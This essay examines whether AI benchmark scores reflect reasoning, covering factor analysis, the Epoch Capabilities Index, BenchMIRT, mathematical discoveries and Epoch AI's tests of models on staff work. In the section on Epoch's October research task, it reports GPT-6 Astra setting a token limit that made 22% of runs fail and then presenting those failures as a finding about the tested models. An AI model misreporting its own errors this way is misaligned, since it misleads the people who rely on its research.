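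PetriBench's own results give some sign that it measures more than overall strength. Koussios and colleagues found the weighted average of the task scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 91.7% of that variation on the Easy level, 87.3% on Medium and 78.9% on Hard. If every pair of tasks were equally correlated, these shares would imply correlations of about 0.9 on Easy and a little over 0.7 on Hard. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had the best Easy score of any configuration, 96.8%, but scored only 41.3% on Hard. Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort scored 92.7% on Easy and 71.7% on Hard.

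The harder puzzles thus seem to reveal differences that a general ranking misses, as one would hope from a gated benchmark. But part of the change may be noise. On the Hard level, 17 of the 36 configurations scored within three points of the 25% expected from guessing, so the differences among them mean very little.

### A single scale for all models

Epoch AI relies on agreement between benchmarks to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. It estimates one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each benchmark. As with single items, models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale as long as other results connect them.

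According to Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

A model with a higher overall score can still be weaker in a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used single-field versions of the index. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 3 points in software engineering.

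Lee's overall scores for the two models were 166 and 164, and those in the October newsletter were 169 and 166. The models had the same names both times, so the difference probably comes from new benchmark results or a refitted scale. The leading models are also about two or three points apart, so comparing scores within one edition of the index is safer than comparing across editions.

Agreement between tests is more convincing when the tests look very different. Epoch AI also had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long run. Astra won 98% of its games at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, and the other models tested won almost none. Because the game is nearly ten years old, the models have a lot of prior knowledge of it, so the researchers also tried a sequel released in 2026. Astra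 won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so we can't tell from this result how much prior knowledge helped, but it suggests that Astra's success in the original game didn't come entirely from knowing that game.

### How many abilities the scores reflect

Researchers often use *factor analysis* to find out whether one ability or several lie behind a set of scores. They start with a table with a row per model and a column per benchmark. A program then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the columns. If models that do well at algebra also do well at geometry but not at translation, the program will probably find one factor for mathematics and another for translation.

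Studies of language models have found very few factors, though they disagree about the number. The ADeLe Team cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year by David Ilić that found one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a similar method and found two, which Burnham named general capability and "claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

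When one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, a new test's correlation with reasoning tests is weak evidence that it measures reasoning, because it will correlate almost as strongly with tests of knowledge or translation. Factor analysis also doesn't show what the factor is, so calling it reasoning is the researchers' interpretation.

### Separating ability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor found by an ordinary factor analysis is the number of parameters, mistaken for an ability. Factor analysis comes from research on people, who have no single design setting that largely determines how well they do on every test, as size does for language models.

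An invented example shows how size can disguise the difference between related and unrelated tests. Suppose a set of Petri net puzzles, a set of logic puzzles and a quiz on rare facts each correlate 0.9 with model size. The Petri net puzzles correlate 0.95 with the logic puzzles and 0.85 with the quiz. Both figures look like strong agreement. The correlation between two tests $x$ and $y$ among models of the same size $z$ is

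$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

After controlling for model size, scores on the Petri net puzzles correlate at 0.74 with scores on the logic puzzles and at 0.21 with scores on the trivia quiz. The Petri net puzzles therefore have much more in common with logic than with trivia, which is both convergent and discriminant evidence.

Removing size altogether would go too far, because larger models may really reason better. Kearns therefore lets size affect the abilities and lets the abilities affect the scores. In simplified form:

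$$\text{ability}_k = \alpha_k + \beta_k \log(\text{size}) + u_k$$

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\text{ability}_k + \varepsilon_j$$

The term $u_k$ is the part of ability $k$ that size doesn't explain, so it would be high for a small model with unusually good training in logic. The weight $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much benchmark $j$ depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_j$ is measurement error, such as the effect of a few wrong answer keys. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, while a rival method from computer science, which predicts scores on new tasks from a few averages of scores on old tasks, has no term for measurement error.

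Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The combined model fitted the scores better than factor analysis did on measures that penalise needless complexity, and it no longer had the dominant factor that had been a proxy for language model size. The combined model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer science method did.

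This is a sensible way to look for reasoning as something separate from general strength. It would be harder to apply to the models people now argue about, because their developers often keep parameter counts secret and size no longer determines how strong a model is. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on PetriBench's Hard level between medium and its highest effort, with the same parameters. A current version of Kearns's model would need to include how much working each AI model writes out, as well as its size.

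### What BenchMIRT separates

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyzes individual questions instead of benchmark averages. It uses a version of item response theory in which each model has several abilities and each question can depend on any of them. The data covered 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. Without labels identifying the benchmarks, the program found two main dimensions in every run, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety.

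The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The safety scale runs in reverse, so a correlation of −0.90 is a strong match.

| Benchmark | What its makers meant to test | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam-style questions | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.72 | −0.34 |
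| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |

BBQ fails a discriminant check. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, is supposed to reveal prejudice about age, but a model also has to keep track of who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore come from confusion rather than bias.

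The method clearly separates a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests from its other abilities. It is much less clear that the "general reasoning" dimension measures reasoning. WMDP's questions cover dangerous facts about biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model earns a high score by not providing them. The dimension's correlation of −0.89 with WMDP scores means that models high on the dimension tend to provide the facts. The dimension therefore correlates more strongly with a test of specialist knowledge than with competition mathematics, where one would expect reasoning to matter most, so "general capability" seems a better name for it.

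Separating reasoning from knowledge would take a different mix of tests, with some that need only recall and others, such as PetriBench, that need hardly any. Ai2 acknowledges that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The estimates are still useful for predicting whether a model will pass a question it has not yet answered. These predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's average score on that benchmark.

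### The objection to finding abilities this way

The ADeLe Team, whose own system rates the demands of each item in advance, thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for language models. It has worked for people because the human population changes slowly and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. With language models, each new generation changes which abilities vary, and so which can show up as factors. The benchmarks are also too alike. Burnham's analysis, for instance, used mostly mathematics and reasoning tests.

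The team adds that models can't both have only one to three underlying abilities and be "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others.

The objection about populations and tests is convincing, and the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors support it. The point about jaggedness is weaker. A single factor can explain most of the variation among a hundred models of very different strength and still miss important differences between two strong ones. Astra and Fable 5.1 are close on the general index, but their order reverses in software engineering. Factor analysis is therefore a poor way to list a model's abilities, but a benchmark's makers can still use it to detect when scores on their reasoning test follow the same pattern as scores on tests of everything else.

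### From benchmark problems to open problems

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that high scores can reflect real ability. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable models led the FrontierMath benchmark. By July, a Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor near every point, other polynomial formulas can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

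This result rules out most of the rival explanations for a high benchmark score. The model's knowledge surely helped, but it couldn't have memorised the counterexample, because nobody knew it. A faulty answer key can't explain the result either, since there was no key and anyone can check the calculation. Luck is also unlikely, because there are far too many possibilities to try one by one. But the model and the people using it shared the work, so the result doesn't show how much the model could have done alone.

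Other high-scoring models have similar achievements. According to OpenAI's introduction of GPT-6 Astra, the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems before it nearly completed FrontierMath's Tier 4. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model with the ECI record also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

The most famous results are less useful for judging benchmarks. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Outsiders can't run an internal model on FrontierMath or PetriBench, so they can't check whether its scores would have predicted the disproof. These results show that AI can do outstanding mathematics, but they are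 little help in judging whether one public model's 10-point lead over another means anything.

Even a public model's score may partly reflect another model's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators couldn't test Fable 5 fully. Anthropic's filters looked for prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and the model refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This probably had little effect on mathematics tests, but it could lower Fable 5's rank in a broad index.

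A list of discoveries also leaves out the failures. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 200 chance of solving a famous problem per attempt. If mathematicians give the model with the higher benchmark score 200 attempts and the other model 20, the first has a 63% chance of at least one success and the second has a 10% chance. The discoveries would then seem to confirm the benchmark, although the models are equally good at solving the problem. People do take their hardest problems to the leading model, so real lists of discoveries must have some of this bias.

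FrontierMath Erdős avoids the problem by giving every model the same open conjectures and the same budget. Astra, which leads on Tier 4, also came first on this test, but its two successes are too few to confirm the ranking. A similar fixed list with more solvable problems would be the best available test of whether mathematics benchmarks predict discoveries.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

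Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Stewart explains that each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

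*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models on each task against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

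In November, Hong returned to the question with newer models and graded their work by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

The models' failures were mostly in judgement. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it. They did best on the data centre work, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

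In an October research task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own token limit had caused them. Other failures had less to do with reasoning. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

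### How badly the index failed

No model met the employee standard, but that isn't a flaw in the ECI. The index compares models with each other, and no score on it corresponds to an acceptable employee. A rule that requires every item on a list is also very easy to fail. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would still fail nearly two tasks in three.

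The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is a more serious failure, though some of it may be chance. If one model's lead over the other varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average lead in a test like October's, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{11}$, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its true size could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30.

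Another test of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. So a benchmark may predict results on one test of real work but not on another. A company choosing a model for research reports would learn more from trying both than from the index or either of these tests.

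The index is better at predicting larger differences between models. In October, Epoch found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the leading closed models did well on coding and data analysis. The open models also tend to score lower on benchmarks. This agreement supports the index, but almost any test that separates strong models from weak ones would have predicted the same gap.

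### Famous problems and ordinary tasks

The same family of models helped to refute an old conjecture yet failed every task at a small research organisation. This is partly because mathematical discoveries reflect a model's best attempts, while the office tasks measured its typical performance. In mathematics, people can make many attempts and keep only the best. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, provided that someone can recognise the success. On the office tasks, Epoch allowed a single attempt and counted every missed requirement.

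Success is much easier to recognise in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in Lean. No program can check whether a chart is clear or a finding is important, and models can't reliably judge such things in each other's work either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains why people grade the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. In one case, catching a faked 3D image required opening the project and inspecting the shapes, which an AI judge won't do if it can't operate the software well.

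Gated benchmarks nearly always use answers that a program can check, so it isn't surprising that their scores predict success at open problems in mathematics better than success at office work. This supports treating a high FrontierMath score as a sign of mathematical reasoning. It counts against treating the score as a sign of every kind of reasoning, since designing an informative experiment or noticing a flaw in one's own setup also takes reasoning.

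The type of failure also changes as models improve. Claude Fable 5 led on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, but fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that required combining several sources. Score gaps on such a test therefore mostly reflect basic execution when the models are weak and come closer to measuring reasoning when they are strong.

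AI agents have improved quickly at paid work, though most of their results still fall short. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share of Remote Labor Index projects completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. Benchmark scores rose over the same period, which loosely supports the idea that they predict performance on paid work. But the testers had also given the agents better tools, up to 24 hours of computing time per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so improved models account for only part of the gain.

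None of these comparisons isolates reasoning, because the models that reason best usually have other advantages too. A better test would compare models with the same overall strength, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's tasks, which vary in how much inference they need. If the model with the higher PetriBench score did better on the research design tasks but no better on the graphics, the puzzles would have predicted a difference that the general index could not. Repeating this with a few dozen pairs would be expensive because people have to grade the work, but it would test whether the puzzles measure something distinct from general capability, which a correlation of 0.94 with a general index can't show.
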